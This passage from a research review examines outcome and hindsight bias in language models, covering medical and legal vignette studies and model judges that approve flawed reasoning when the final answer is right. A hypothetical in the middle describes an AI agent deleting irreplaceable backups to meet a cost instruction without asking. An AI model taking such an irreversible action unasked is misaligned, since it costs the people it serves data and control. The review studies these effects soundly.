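The emergency case also lacked a no-outcome control, so it is unclear whether the death lowered GPT-4's rating of the treatment or the recovery raised it. Human studies differ on which is more common. Among Gupta and colleagues' physicians, good outcomes raised ratings more than bad outcomes lowered them. Among the Dutch doctors, the bad outcome accounted for nearly all of the effect in the abdominal pain case, while the good outcome mattered more in the chest pain case, probably because few doctors approved of the care to begin with.

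Part of an outcome effect may also come from hindsight bias. Plaum and colleagues asked doctors to estimate the probability of a bad outcome in each case. For the abdominal pain patient, the average estimate was 14.9% among doctors who had not been told the outcome and 32.4% among those told it was bad. GPT-4 may also have overestimated the danger after being told of the death, but a single question about whether the treatment was appropriate can't separate hindsight bias from outcome bias.

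Finally, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are several generations behind the models now in use. A simple warning about cognitive biases would probably not have fixed the problem in models of GPT-4's generation, since *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025) found that such a warning reduced overall bias by only 6.9%. That paper's experiments can't show whether newer training has done more to reduce bias.

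The outcome clearly biased GPT-4 in this case. The model may well have been more biased than doctors would have been, but researchers would have to give both the same cases and rating scale to establish that.

### People and their digital twins rate the same operation

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a comparison in *Twin-2K-500*. They gave Baron and Hershey's bypass case to a large sample of Americans and then to a model imitating those respondents.

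In early 2025, the 2,058 participants answered about 500 questions covering their personality, abilities, finances and opinions. The researchers put each participant's answers in a prompt and told a model to answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. The prompt left out the person's answers to the bias experiments, so the model could not copy them. The main tests used GPT-4.1-mini.

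Each participant read one version of the bypass case and rated the physician's decision on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died, a difference of 0.78. A few weeks later, the same people rated the same version again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04, a difference of 0.60. The gap narrowed mainly because people rated the decision higher than before when the patient died.

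The two versions differ in the stated risk as well as the outcome, so these differences are not quite outcome effects. The operation kills 8% of patients in the version where it succeeded, but only 2% in the version where the patient died. The expected benefits are identical, so the physician whose patient died had made the better decision, and people still rated it lower. If the lower risk raised their ratings at all, the effect of the death alone must have been larger than 0.78. Aiyer and colleagues stated a risk of 8% in both versions and found an effect of 1.36, although with different participants.

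The digital twins always rated the decision between "correct" and "clearly correct", and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. GPT-4.1-mini appeared to lack the bias of the people it was imitating, which is the opposite of what Wang and Redelmeier found with GPT-4.

The difference in risk makes the twins' result hard to interpret. Suppose the lower risk raised their ratings by 0.5 points and the death lowered them by 0.5. The two averages would be equal even though the outcome had changed the ratings by half a point. Testing four versions of the case, pairing each level of risk with each result, would separate the two effects. GPT-4.1-mini may also have recognised a textbook case and given the textbook answer, or its ratings may have been so high that they left little room for a difference.

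Toubia and colleagues wonder whether the twins trust doctors more than people do. Another of their questions described a flu with a 10% chance of killing the patient and a vaccine that prevented it but had a 5% chance of causing death. About 45% of the human participants refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. Trust in doctors could explain the twins' favourable ratings after both results, but it can't be a general trait of language models, because GPT-4 readily condemned the emergency treatment.

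Each twin had to predict what a particular person would say. Most people's ratings depended on the result, so an accurate twin should have shown the bias too. The twins reproduced several other human errors, including the framing effect, but not this one, which means that GPT-4.1-mini imitated people poorly on this question. The experiment didn't test how the model would rate the physician when it wasn't imitating someone.

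Stated odds may also make the bias easier to avoid, because a model can work out whether a decision was sensible without considering the result. The hindsight-neglect task comes from a 2022 contest to find tasks where larger models do worse. A model reads worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, then must say whether a new bet was worth taking when a good bet has lost or a bad bet has won. Larger models did worse at first, but OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report showed that the model reversed the trend.

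### Advice from a model that knows the result

People increasingly ask a model for help with a decision after something has gone wrong. The model's advice could correct their outcome bias or help them justify it. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that began as a unit of the British government, tested this in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) also covers three other biases.

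In the outcome bias scenario, participants imagined driving a taxi to the airport for a passenger who cared only about arriving on time. A very accurate app showed that 15% of drivers were late on the express route and 11% on the industrial route. All participants were told they had taken the industrial route. For half of them the journey went smoothly, and for the other half a truck held them up and the passenger missed the flight. Participants then chose a route for the next airport run.

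The industrial route was still the better choice after a delay. If the app's figure came from 1,000 journeys, one more late arrival would raise it only from 11% to about 11.1%. But among participants who had no help from a model, the share who chose the express route was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight than after the smooth journey.

The other participants had access to an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose prompt included the whole scenario and its result. One group could consult it if they wished. Another had to send it at least one message before answering. The last group also had to message it, but their assistant was told to ask questions that would make them reflect and not to give answers.

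| Help from the model | Gap between bad and good result | Participants who finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 points | 94% |
| Optional | 26 points | 83% |
| Required, with direct advice | 10 points | 70% |
| Required, with questions only | 25 points | 65% |

Only the group that had to get direct advice differed significantly from the group without help. This is indirect evidence about Gemini itself, because if Gemini had recommended the express route whenever the passenger missed the flight, its advice should have preserved or widened the gap.

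BIT's regression table is mislabelled. It shows people leaving the industrial route after the smooth journey, which contradicts the text and makes little sense. If the labels for the two results are swapped, 65% of participants without help chose the express route after the missed flight and 33% after the smooth journey. With direct advice, about 31% and 20% did. The advice would then have moved people towards the better route after either journey, with a larger effect after the missed flight.

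The larger problem is that nearly a third of those who had to consult the assistant for direct advice left before the end, compared with 6% of those without the assistant. The people who left also differed from those who stayed. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, accounting for this could substantially shrink or even reverse the reduction in outcome bias. The experiment also measured what people would do next, whereas Baron and Hershey's participants rated a decision already made. Someone could switch routes after a delay and still think the original choice was reasonable.

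The assistant's advice weakened the sunk cost effect, in which money already spent sways a decision about the future, from 29 points to 16. But it strengthened the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. BIT found in its own trials that the assistant could identify the decoy as a marketing trick and then recommend the option the trick promotes. When BIT took the assistant away and gave participants new sunk cost and decoy problems, those who had used it did no better than those who hadn't. BIT did not run this follow-up test for outcome bias.

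## How models assign foreseeability, negligence and blame after harm

A court deciding a negligence case must judge the risk as it appeared beforehand, although it already knows what went wrong. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, people are negligent if they should have been aware of a substantial risk, and reckless if they were aware of it and took it without justification. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, stress that the relevant risk is the one a reasonable person would have seen at the time, not the one apparent in hindsight.

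Knowledge of the harm can distort the verdict in three steps:

1. The reviewer learns that the harm happened and judges it to have been more likely than they otherwise would have.
2. If the harm was that likely, a reasonable person would have noticed the risk, so the reviewer finds negligence.
3. Negligent people deserve more blame than unlucky ones, so the reviewer assigns more blame.

Only the first step contains a mistake, and the other two follow correctly from its wrong estimate. Suppose a reasonable farmer buys flood barriers whenever the chance of a flood is above 10%. A reviewer who would have put the chance at 6% beforehand, but puts it at 15% after a flood, will apply this rule correctly and still blame a farmer who reasonably bought no barriers.

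Legal training doesn't reliably prevent hindsight bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case either with or without its outcome. According to the summary in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, the judges who knew the outcome found the specific harm that occurred more foreseeable, which led more of them to find negligence. The two groups did not differ on whether some kind of harm was foreseeable. The judges had only one to eight years of experience.

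### The flood at the strawberry farm

Kneer and Skoczeń tested judgments of foreseeability, negligence and blame with a story about Ms. Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses seasonal workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She has paid for flood protection in previous years without needing it. This year she believes there will be no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending, the river stays low all season. In the other, a torrential downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the lodgings, and a worker and his two children die.

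In the first experiment, 169 Americans each read one ending and answered six questions. They estimated how likely a flood had been "from an objective point of view" and rated whether Ms. Russel had good reasons to believe there would be none. Kneer and Skoczeń reversed the second rating and used it to measure subjective probability, the risk as she could have seen it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether she was aware of a substantial risk (recklessness), whether she should have been aware of one (negligence), how blameworthy she was and how much punishment she deserved.

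All six ratings were higher after the flood, with the smallest effect on recklessness (d = 0.33) and the largest on punishment (d = 1.18). The blame ratings fitted the chain well. People who read about the flood thought Ms. Russel had less reason to feel safe, so they found her more negligent and blamed her more. Once Kneer and Skoczeń accounted for those two ratings, the outcome had no significant effect of its own on blame. But about two-thirds of the effect on punishment came directly from the outcome.

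Correlations between answers can't prove that one answer caused another, but a further experiment supports the causal chain by targeting its first step, the ending's effect on probability judgments. When an expert witness put the chance of a flood that year at 5%, the ending no longer had a significant effect on either kind of probability, on recklessness or on negligence. It still affected blame (d = 0.38) and punishment (d = 0.63), but less than before.

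It is less clear how much of the original effect was an error. The basic story doesn't give the odds of a flood, so whether one happens is evidence about those odds. Suppose a reader thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, for a best estimate of 15%. After a flood, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the yearly chance is 25% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.05) ≈ 83%, and the best estimate rises to about 22%. After a dry season, the best estimate falls to about 14%. An unbiased reader's estimates would therefore differ by about 8 percentage points between the two endings.

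Kneer and Skoczeń answer this objection with an experiment in which 84 people read about two farmers side by side, one with each ending. On each question except punishment, more than 60% gave both farmers the same rating; on punishment, 49% did. They conclude that people don't think the outcome should affect judgments of probability or negligence, and that the effect in the first experiment was therefore a bias. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, a study of how outcomes affect responsibility, also found that the effect on blame fell by half when people saw both outcomes, though juries normally see only one.

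The side-by-side result doesn't fully settle whether the difference reflects hindsight bias or rational updating. Readers who assume that both farms face the same risk have seen one flood and one dry season, and should use both to make a single estimate. Readers who have seen only the flood should make a higher one. Nobes (2023), which also traced the effect on blame mainly to perceived negligence, discusses this alternative to hindsight bias. Rational updating justifies the negligence ratings less easily than the probability estimates, because a flood reveals something about the river but very little about what Ms. Russel could have known, especially if nobody foresaw the rain.

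### Four models read the same story

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, gave the flood story to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat 70b. They copied a version of the human experiment in which participants estimated both probabilities before and after learning the ending. Each model's first estimates stayed in the conversation, so it could have repeated them. The researchers ran 100 sessions per model and told the models to answer with numbers only.

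Before reading the ending, the two groups of sessions gave similar estimates for every model except Llama. Both groups had read the same text so far, so Llama's difference was presumably due to chance. After reading the ending, GPT-4, Claude and Llama gave significantly higher ratings on all six measures when the flood had happened. Their effects ranged from d = 1.43 to d = 5.97, while the largest effect among people was d = 0.83. Gemini showed large effects on the two probabilities but no significant effect on the other four measures. Only 28 of its 100 sessions produced usable answers, so its results are weak evidence.

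Almeida and colleagues also repeated the side-by-side experiment. The table compares people with Claude 2.1, with all effects given as d.

| Measure | People, one ending | Claude, one ending | People, both endings | Claude, both endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective probability | 0.49 | 5.97 | 0.26 or less | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 0.12 | 5.21 | 0.26 or less | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 0.46 | 5.77 | 0.26 | 1.73 |
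| Blame | 0.56 | 4.47 | 0.49 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 0.83 | 2.86 | 0.63 | 5.62 |

These figures show that the models' effects were much larger than people's, but only when measured in standard deviations. The models' standard deviations were smaller, averaging 0.88 within a condition, compared with 1.62 for people. Among people, the flood raised the negligence rating by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Claude's effect was 5.77 standard deviations. If its standard deviation equaled the models' average, its rating rose by about 5.1 points, close to the maximum of 6. If its standard deviation was only 0.2, the rise was about 1.2 points, not much more than among people.

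Almeida and colleagues also analysed the ratings in points. On every measure, the effect of the ending differed significantly among the five groups (people and the four models), but this test doesn't show which models differed from people. They attribute the exaggeration partly to the models' lower variance. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by choosing the temperature at which each model's answers varied most like people's, but the standard deviations for Claude 3 and GPT-4o were still only about half the human figure.

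Another experiment by Almeida and colleagues suggests that models exaggerate human tendencies, and this evidence doesn't rely on standard deviations. A company chairman approves a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also harm the environment or, in the other version, help it. In the original human study, 82% of participants said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% said he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini said the harm was intentional in 100% of their responses and the help was intentional in 0%. The chairman knew about the side effect in advance, so this isn't an outcome effect. A yes-or-no question can also turn a modest leaning into a unanimous answer.

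The side-by-side results varied much more between models. GPT-4 put the objective probability of a flood at 50% for both farmers in all 99 usable sessions, and its ratings of their negligence and recklessness did not differ significantly. But it assigned much more blame and punishment to the farmer whose workers died. A difference in estimated risk cannot explain that gap, which looks more like outcome bias or a view that worse results deserve more blame. The outcome's effects on Claude's ratings of negligence and recklessness shrank but stayed large, while most of its effects on Llama's ratings grew.

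GPT-4, Claude and Llama were therefore clearly sensitive to the outcome, and probably more so than people. But the table does not show that Claude was twelve times as biased about negligence. The experiment also used a single story and models from 2023 that had no chance to reason before answering.

A repetition with current models could borrow the hindsight test from *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026). Jhang tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. One prompt reveals an outcome and asks for a prediction based on the situation alone. Another reveals the outcome and asks how likely it is to be true. Separating these questions prevents a correct answer of nearly 100% to the second from being counted as hindsight bias. Jhang asks only about probability, so a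 legal version would have to add questions about negligence and blame.

### Why ignoring sympathy is different

Models can ignore some facts that sway human judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The case was based on a real one from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed crimes against civilians, and the main legal question was whether he could be guilty without having specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

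Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received a precedent that required specific direction, and half received one that did not. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or one who publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His character was irrelevant to the legal question, but the judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant, and they gave the precedent less weight than the law required. GPT-4o followed the precedent and disregarded sympathy, as law students had done in a later version of the experiment. Posner and Saran got broadly the same result from many other models.

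This is good evidence that GPT-4o can apply a legal rule without being influenced by the defendant's character. It doesn't test whether GPT-4o can ignore an outcome, because the army the general supplied had committed the same crimes in every version.

Outcomes may also be harder to ignore than a defendant's character. A judge can decide what a precedent requires without thinking about character, but in a negligence case has to think about the harm to decide whether it was foreseeable. Applying the law strictly doesn't remove the bias if the harm has already distorted the estimate of risk. For example, the reviewer who raised the estimated chance of a flood from 6% to 15% still followed the 10% rule exactly.

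Resistance to one irrelevant factor doesn't carry over to others in criminal cases. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rate guilt from 1 to 10 in six simplified Polish cases, each with one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence. Reversing the order of the passages changed GPT-4o's ratings substantially and had a weaker effect of the same kind on GPT-5.2's, although GPT-4o had ignored sympathy in a different experiment.

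### What the person could have known

Negligence depends heavily on what a person knew or could easily have found out. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested how much weight models give to this knowledge. In their vignettes, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a habit that may have contributed to the illness, such as heavy drinking. That patient either knew about the health risk, didn't know but could easily have found out, or didn't know and had no access to the information. The first condition corresponds roughly to recklessness, the second to negligence, and the third to neither.

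Hosseini and colleagues asked 12 models about patients who needed a kidney, one of whom had a harmful habit, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study. They tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning. When the patient with the habit could not have known about the risk, the models reduced that patient's responsibility much more than people did. The models were also less willing to say the patient was at fault for being refused a kidney. When deciding who should get the kidney, they mostly chose at random, whereas people favoured the patient without the habit.

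The models attend to what the patient knew, as an ex ante standard requires. But the patient is ill in every version, so the experiment can't show whether the illness made the risk seem more obvious. The vignettes also state exactly what the patient knew and could have found out. In a real negligence case, the reviewer often has to work out what the person should have known, and hindsight can bias that judgment.

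The models' leniency is consistent with the results of the flood story, because a model that assigns little blame on average can still assign more after a bad outcome. For example, a model could rate blame at 1 after a dry season and 3 after a flood, a two-point difference within the lower half of a seven-point scale.

### Was it a reasonable reading of the instruction?

The same problem arises when someone asks whether an AI agent understood its instructions. In an invented case, a manager tells an agent to cut storage costs. The agent deletes backups more than 90 days old, which saves $4,000. According to the agent's records, there is a 1% chance that anyone will need one of those backups, and the loss would then be $200,000. The expected loss is therefore $2,000, half of what the deletion saves.

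In one ending, the disks keep working. In the other, a disk fails, and the recent backups turn out to contain a damaged copy of the customer records. The only good copy was in a backup that the agent deleted.

A reviewer who knows about the failure might put the chance of needing an old backup at 5%. The expected loss would then be $10,000, more than twice the saving, and the deletion would look careless. The reviewer might also decide that "cut storage costs" obviously never covered backups. But the instruction and the agent's knowledge of what the manager wanted are the same whether or not the disk fails. If the reviewer reads the instruction more narrowly only because the disk failed, the outcome has biased the interpretation as well as the estimate of risk.

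The reviewer may still have a good reason to object to the deletion, because it is reasonable to expect an agent to ask before it destroys something it can't restore. But by that standard, the agent was also wrong in the ending where the disks kept working. If the manager insists after the failure that the backups were off limits, that may not help much either, because the manager is also speaking in hindsight. A message sent before the deletion would be much better evidence of what the manager meant.

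The agent first interpreted the instruction before the deletion, so the outcome could not have swayed it. If it misread the manager or underestimated the risk, that was an ordinary mistake, not hindsight or outcome bias. Only a later review of the deletion can show either bias, even if the same model does both tasks. Tests of how well models interpret instructions before they act therefore don't measure these biases.

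In five studies covering 13 models, Nunes and colleagues tested how models apply a rule when its wording and purpose conflict. For example, if a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy disturbances, a well-behaved guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot defeats the purpose without breaking the wording. Both wording and purpose affected the models' answers, as they did people's. This was also true in new cases written after the training cutoff of the models in the first study.

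In the rule experiment by Almeida and colleagues, people and all four models gave more weight to a rule's purpose when that purpose was morally good. Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, predicted that moral judgments based partly on outcomes would influence how people interpret rules and statutes. If models share that tendency, a bad outcome could change how they interpret an instruction.

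Neither Almeida and colleagues nor Nunes and colleagues varied the outcome when testing how models interpret rules. The restaurant case could easily be adapted to do this. In one version the guide dog lies quietly under the table all evening, in another it bites a waiter, and a control version ends when the owner walks in. The model would say whether bringing the dog in broke the rule, and its answer should be the same in all three.

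## How the final answer affects a model's grading of the reasoning

Language models also grade worked solutions to problems, where the outcome is the final answer. The model sees the question and the final answer when it rates the steps. A correct answer can make bad steps look sound, just as a patient's recovery can make a poor decision look wise.

Suppose pens come in packs of 6, and Maria buys 4 packs and gives away 9 pens. She starts with 6 × 4 = 24 pens and has 24 − 9 = 15 left. Two students go wrong in different ways:

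| Student | Step 1 | Step 2 | Final answer | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 × 4 = 26 | 26 − 9 = 15 | 15 (right) | 2 |
| Ben | 6 × 4 = 26 | 26 − 9 = 17 | 17 (wrong) | 1 |

Ben makes one mistake. Ana makes the same mistake and then another that cancels it, so her answer is correct. Her reasoning should get the lower mark, but a judge who relies on the answer may write that Ana "found the total, subtracted the nine pens and got 15", give her full marks, and mark Ben down because 17 is wrong.

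### Fallacy oversight and the CALM tests

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, introduced CALM, a set of tests for 12 biases in language-model judges. One of these is fallacy oversight, the tendency to overlook faulty reasoning behind a conclusion. For each of 500 questions in mathematics and science, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer, and a judge chose between them. The judge chose again after a model had rewritten one of the answers to make its reasoning illogical without changing its conclusion. The share of choices that stayed the same, called the robustness rate, ranged from 91.7% for ChatGPT to 98.5% for Claude 3.5.

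An unchanged choice is not always a good one, so those scores may not be as excellent as they look. The judge should switch to the other answer if the rewriting ruins the better one. If the rewriting ruins the worse answer, the judge can keep its choice without paying any attention to the reasoning.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff ran CALM's tests on newer judges. In their version, the better answer has the ruined reasoning, so they counted a judge as correct when it switched its choice. GPT-4o switched in 97% of pairs, whereas Ye and colleagues had reported that it kept its choice in 98.4%. The two figures can't measure the same thing, so the 2024 scores are poor evidence about whether judges notice bad reasoning.

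Lukassen and colleagues tested seven language models and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model receives a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Most are language models retrained for this purpose. They are attractive as judges because they are cheap. At the median, a 2026 language model cost 37 times as much per judgment.

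A judge may also change its choice by chance when it gets the same prompt twice. Lukassen and colleagues corrected for this:

overlooked flaws = share of choices that stayed the same − share that change when the same prompt is repeated

GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its choice in 38% of pairs and changed about 3% of its choices when asked again, so it overlooked about 35 flaws per 100 beyond what chance would explain.

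| Judge | Overlooked flaws per 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 1 |
| Five language models from 2026 | 2 to 10 |
| Eight typed decision models | 1 to 12 |

This test is easy, so good results on it don't show that the problem is almost solved. In one rewritten answer, the price of a magazine depends on the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale and the price of a pen on the square root of a dragon's scale. A judge can reject that almost without checking the logic. Both answers in a pair also reach the same correct result, so the result gives the judge no reason to prefer either one. A stricter test has to present a single solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, so that the answer gives the judge a reason to approve it.

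### Right answers with flawed reasoning

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a test from school and competition mathematics problems. They took correct solutions and damaged the reasoning in four ways, leaving the final answer unchanged. They then checked every item by hand.

| Flaw | How the researchers produced it | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Deleted a fact from the question that the solution still uses | 258 |
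| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had Gemini 3 Flash write a solution that merely asserts the answer | 256 |

Nine reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, graded the solutions from 0 to 3. The instructions told them to grade strictly on the validity of the reasoning and included six graded examples. One example gave 1 point to a solution that had the right answer but its steps in the wrong order. Sun and colleagues counted a grade of 3 for a flawed solution as a failure.

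The models could easily do the mathematics. Each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the flawless solutions, and to no more than 2.6% of solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. But when the reasoning was flawed and the answer right, they gave full marks far more often:

| Model | Flawed solutions with full marks |
|---|---|
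| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.3% |
| GPT 5 | 48.4% |
| o1 | 74.8% |

The other four models, which included GPT 6 Astra, fell between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1.

How well the nine models caught flaws depended heavily on the type of flaw. They usually caught circular reasoning, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. Sun and colleagues give exact figures by flaw for three models with downloadable weights. These models had to mark each solution correct or incorrect, and the table shows how often they marked a flawed one correct.

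| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 6.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Missing premise | 31.8% | 37.0% | 26.8% |
| Missing reasoning | 58.9% | 86.3% | 62.5% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 77.2% | 82.8% | 50.0% |

Some of these acceptances reflect a different grading standard more than the influence of the answer. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles and stops again 15 miles before the end. The solution gives the distance remaining after the first stop as 40 miles and the distance between stops as 25 miles, without writing 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 identified the missing step and still gave full marks, as plenty of teachers would. The instructions called for stricter grading, but this example is much weaker evidence of bias than an approval of circular reasoning.

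Models designed for judging had similar trouble. Process reward models score each step of a solution separately, so they should depend less on the answer. Sun and colleagues tested three of them, along with Jev, one of the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues also used. These four judges caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers. Jev had missed only 2 in 100 of CALM's absurd rewrites, so it was worse at catching these subtler flaws.

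The way process reward models are trained may explain part of this. To avoid paying people to label steps, developers often have a model complete the solution many times from a given step and score the step by how often the completions reach the right answer. A strong model can fix missing or confused reasoning and still reach the right answer, so a faulty step can get a high score. Sun and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it.

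### How people graded the solutions

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 Americans with at least a secondary education. Each solved three school-level problems and graded nine solutions to other problems, using the same scale and examples as the models. People solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 74.5% of the solutions with flawed reasoning and a right answer. Their grading was close to chance when a step was missing, which suggests that people, like the models, find this flaw hard to detect.

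The share of solutions that received full marks shows how much the answer mattered:

| Judge | Sound reasoning, right answer | Flawed reasoning, right answer | Flawed reasoning, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.1% | 25.5% | 19.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% or more | 16.6% | 2.6% or less |
| GPT 5 | 90.5% or more | 48.4% | 2.6% or less |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives a rough outcome effect of 5.8 percentage points for people, at least 14 for Claude Fable 5 and at least 45 for GPT 5. By this measure, both models show more outcome bias than people, even though Claude Fable 5 was better than people at rejecting flawed solutions with right answers.

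The comparison has two weaknesses. People graded only the easier problems, while the models also graded competition problems, on which they did worse. The models could also nearly always tell when an answer was right, but people failed to solve about a fifth of the problems, and a right answer is unlikely to sway a grader who doesn't know it is right.

The flaws also differ between the last two columns. Solutions with wrong answers contained ordinary mistakes, such as bad arithmetic, rather than missing or shuffled steps, and ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot. Differences in style are a less likely explanation, because five of the models still caught between 88.8% and 99.6% of errors when Sun and colleagues matched the style of the wrong solutions to that of the originals.

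People spent less time grading solutions than solving problems, but the models wrote more text when grading the flawed solutions than when solving problems. The models' grading failures therefore did not come from a lack of effort.

### What the models wrote while grading

Sun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 sort the models' chains of thought by how they approached the task. In independent solving, the model works out the problem itself and compares its answer with the student's. In step tracing, it follows the student's solution line by line. A second set of labels describes how the model dealt with the flaw:

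- **Blind endorsement:** the model misses the flaw and praises the steps.
- **Forced rationalization:** the model notices something odd and invents a reason to accept it.
- **Strict rejection:** the model identifies the flaw and lowers the grade.

Models often solved the problem themselves, which is an obvious route to failure because the student's answer in these solutions always matches their own. GPT-5.4, for example, graded a solution that stated the number of hours left on Friday before working out the hours for Monday to Thursday. The model recalculated every value, found that they all agreed, called the order "not ideal" and gave full marks. Endorsement and rationalization largely disappeared when the student's answer was wrong.

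These labels are only a rough guide. When the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, their labels matched Haiku's for 73% of the approaches and 75% of the responses to the flaw. For models whose full reasoning is hidden, Haiku's labels were based only on a summary.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The student gives a circular solution, inventing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declaring that there must be 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave full marks on the grounds that the student had in effect solved t + 2t = 60. Sun and colleagues call this a rationalization because the student never wrote that equation. But the student did describe 20 as "the value which, when doubled to represent cars, completes the set of 60", which is the same equation in words. The student never solves it, so GPT 6 Astra was too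 generous, but it did have a basis for finding the equation in the student's work.

### Looking inside the models: probes and patching

A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its verdict. Sun and colleagues therefore examined the activations of four models with downloadable weights. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or part of a word).

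A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from the numbers a model computes internally. Here the property was whether a solution's reasoning was valid. The researchers trained the probe on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples of both kinds. It was right less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

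That drop may reflect how the probe was trained. In every training example, the model's verdict matched the truth, so the probe may have learned to predict the verdict instead of the validity. It would then fail whenever the model was fooled. Sun and colleagues partly addressed this by training another probe on examples that included fooled cases with the correct labels. It still did little better than chance on fooled cases in GPT-oss-20B.

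The average combines flaws with different results. GPT-oss-20B rejected only 22.8% of shuffled solutions, but a probe trained on all the groups identified 84.0% of them as flawed. For missing premises, the model rejected 68.2% and the probe identified 66.4%. The activations therefore contained plenty of information about shuffling that the model's verdicts did not reflect, but little such information about missing premises. The model may have represented the steps as out of order without counting this as a flaw.

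Probes only find correlations. To test whether the answer actually influences the verdict, Sun and colleagues used patching, which replaces some of a model's activations while it is running:

1. They took a flawed solution with a right answer that the model had accepted.
2. They made a copy in which only the answer was different, for example 10 instead of 9.
3. They ran the model on the copy and saved its activations at the answer tokens.
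4. They ran the model on the original solution but substituted the saved activations at those tokens.
5. They let the model write its evaluation and recorded whether it now rejected the solution.

They did this at all layers at once and, separately, at the single layer where the probe worked best. For comparison, they also changed the answer in the text. The table shows how often an acceptance turned into a rejection.

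| Model | Answer changed in the text | Patched at all layers | Patched at one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

This is good evidence that the answer helps cause the verdict in these four models, because the steps were the same in both runs. Keeping the steps the same also avoids comparing different kinds of flaws. Patching at all layers provides little evidence beyond what changing the text provides, since both give the model a different answer. The single-layer result is more informative about where in the network the answer affects the verdict.

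But patching doesn't show that a model notices the bad reasoning once the right answer is gone, because the new answer is wrong and the model can reject the solution for that alone. GPT-oss-20B accepted an algebra solution that was mostly empty jargon. After patching, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21. Sun and colleagues count this as strict rejection, but the model's stated reason was the wrong answer, not the jargon. The judge would also reject Ana's solution if she changed her 15 to 16, even if it still hadn't noticed that 6 × 4 is not 26.

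Sun and colleagues also overstate their findings when they describe a valid answer as causally necessary for the failures. After patching at all layers removed the right answer, the models still accepted between 14% and 48% of the flawed solutions they had accepted before. The experiments do not establish why the models behave this way. The researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards right answers without checking the steps, but they did not compare models trained in different ways. They also could not patch the closed models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT 6 Astra.

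### When a right answer is evidence of sound steps

A judge has some reason to trust a solution that ends in the right answer. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are sound and all 60 reach the right answer, while 12 of the 40 flawed ones also reach it by luck or from memory. A right answer then raises the probability that the steps are sound from 60% to 60/72 ≈ 83%, and a wrong answer lowers it to zero.

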